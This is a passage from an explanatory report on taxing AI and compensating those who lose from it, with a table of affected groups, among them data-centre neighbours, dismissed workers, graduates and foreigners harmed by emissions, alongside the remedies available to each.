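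Companies could also move abroad. Profits are the easiest to move, since a company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. It can also train a model almost anywhere with enough power and chips. A country's users are much harder to move, which is why Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxing the use of AI, even if the model runs abroad. They also recommend that governments coordinate their taxes. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* points to the international agreement on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies, though the agreement doesn't address AI explicitly. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main provisions, which weakens it for the companies most relevant to taxing AI.

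AI companies can afford lobbyists, while the people a tax is supposed to help are scattered and mostly unorganised. Faivre and Cen therefore expect the companies to press for exemptions. They also note that the revenue may go to something else unless the law reserves it for those people.

Even a generous fund would do little for people with large losses if it paid everyone the same. If a public fund held $1 trillion of AI shares and paid out 4% a year, each of about 130 million American households would get roughly $300 a year. That would spread the gains from ownership far more widely than the stock market does, but a translator who had lost $25,000 of income would get the same $300 as the client who replaced her with a chatbot. Jackson and Kanik's model suggests that AI's gains could be large enough to cover such losses, but a government would still have to identify the people who had them.

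### Who still has no way to recover a loss

| Who loses | What could cover or prevent the loss | Does it work now? |
|---|---|---|
| Households that pay for a data centre's power lines | Large-load tariffs and the federal law | In some states, mainly for new data centres |
| Households that pay higher market prices for power | Charges above cost, or a duty to bring new supply | Hardly anywhere |
| People beside a data centre | Community benefit agreements and local permits | Where officials negotiate well |
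| People downwind of power plants | Emission standards and pollution charges | They prevent some harm but pay nobody |
| Employees who lose their jobs | Unemployment insurance | Partly, usually for up to six months |
| Freelancers, and graduates whom nobody hired | Taxes on AI that fund wider support | No |
| People in other countries harmed by climate change | International funds | Hardly at all |

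Graduates who can't find a first job are especially hard to compensate because they can't show that AI is the reason. A US programme that stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 offered retraining and income support to people who lost their jobs to imports, but only after the government had established that trade was the cause. A similar programme for AI could help a dismissed call-centre worker, but not a 23-year-old who applied to a company that had stopped hiring beginners, because nobody can say whether she would otherwise have got the job.

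Foreigners harmed by American emissions can't vote for the politicians who could tax those emissions. By 2025, governments had pledged less than $1 billion in total to the United Nations fund for losses from climate change, a small fraction of the damage that American data centres alone do abroad each year. The United States had also given up its seat on the fund's board.
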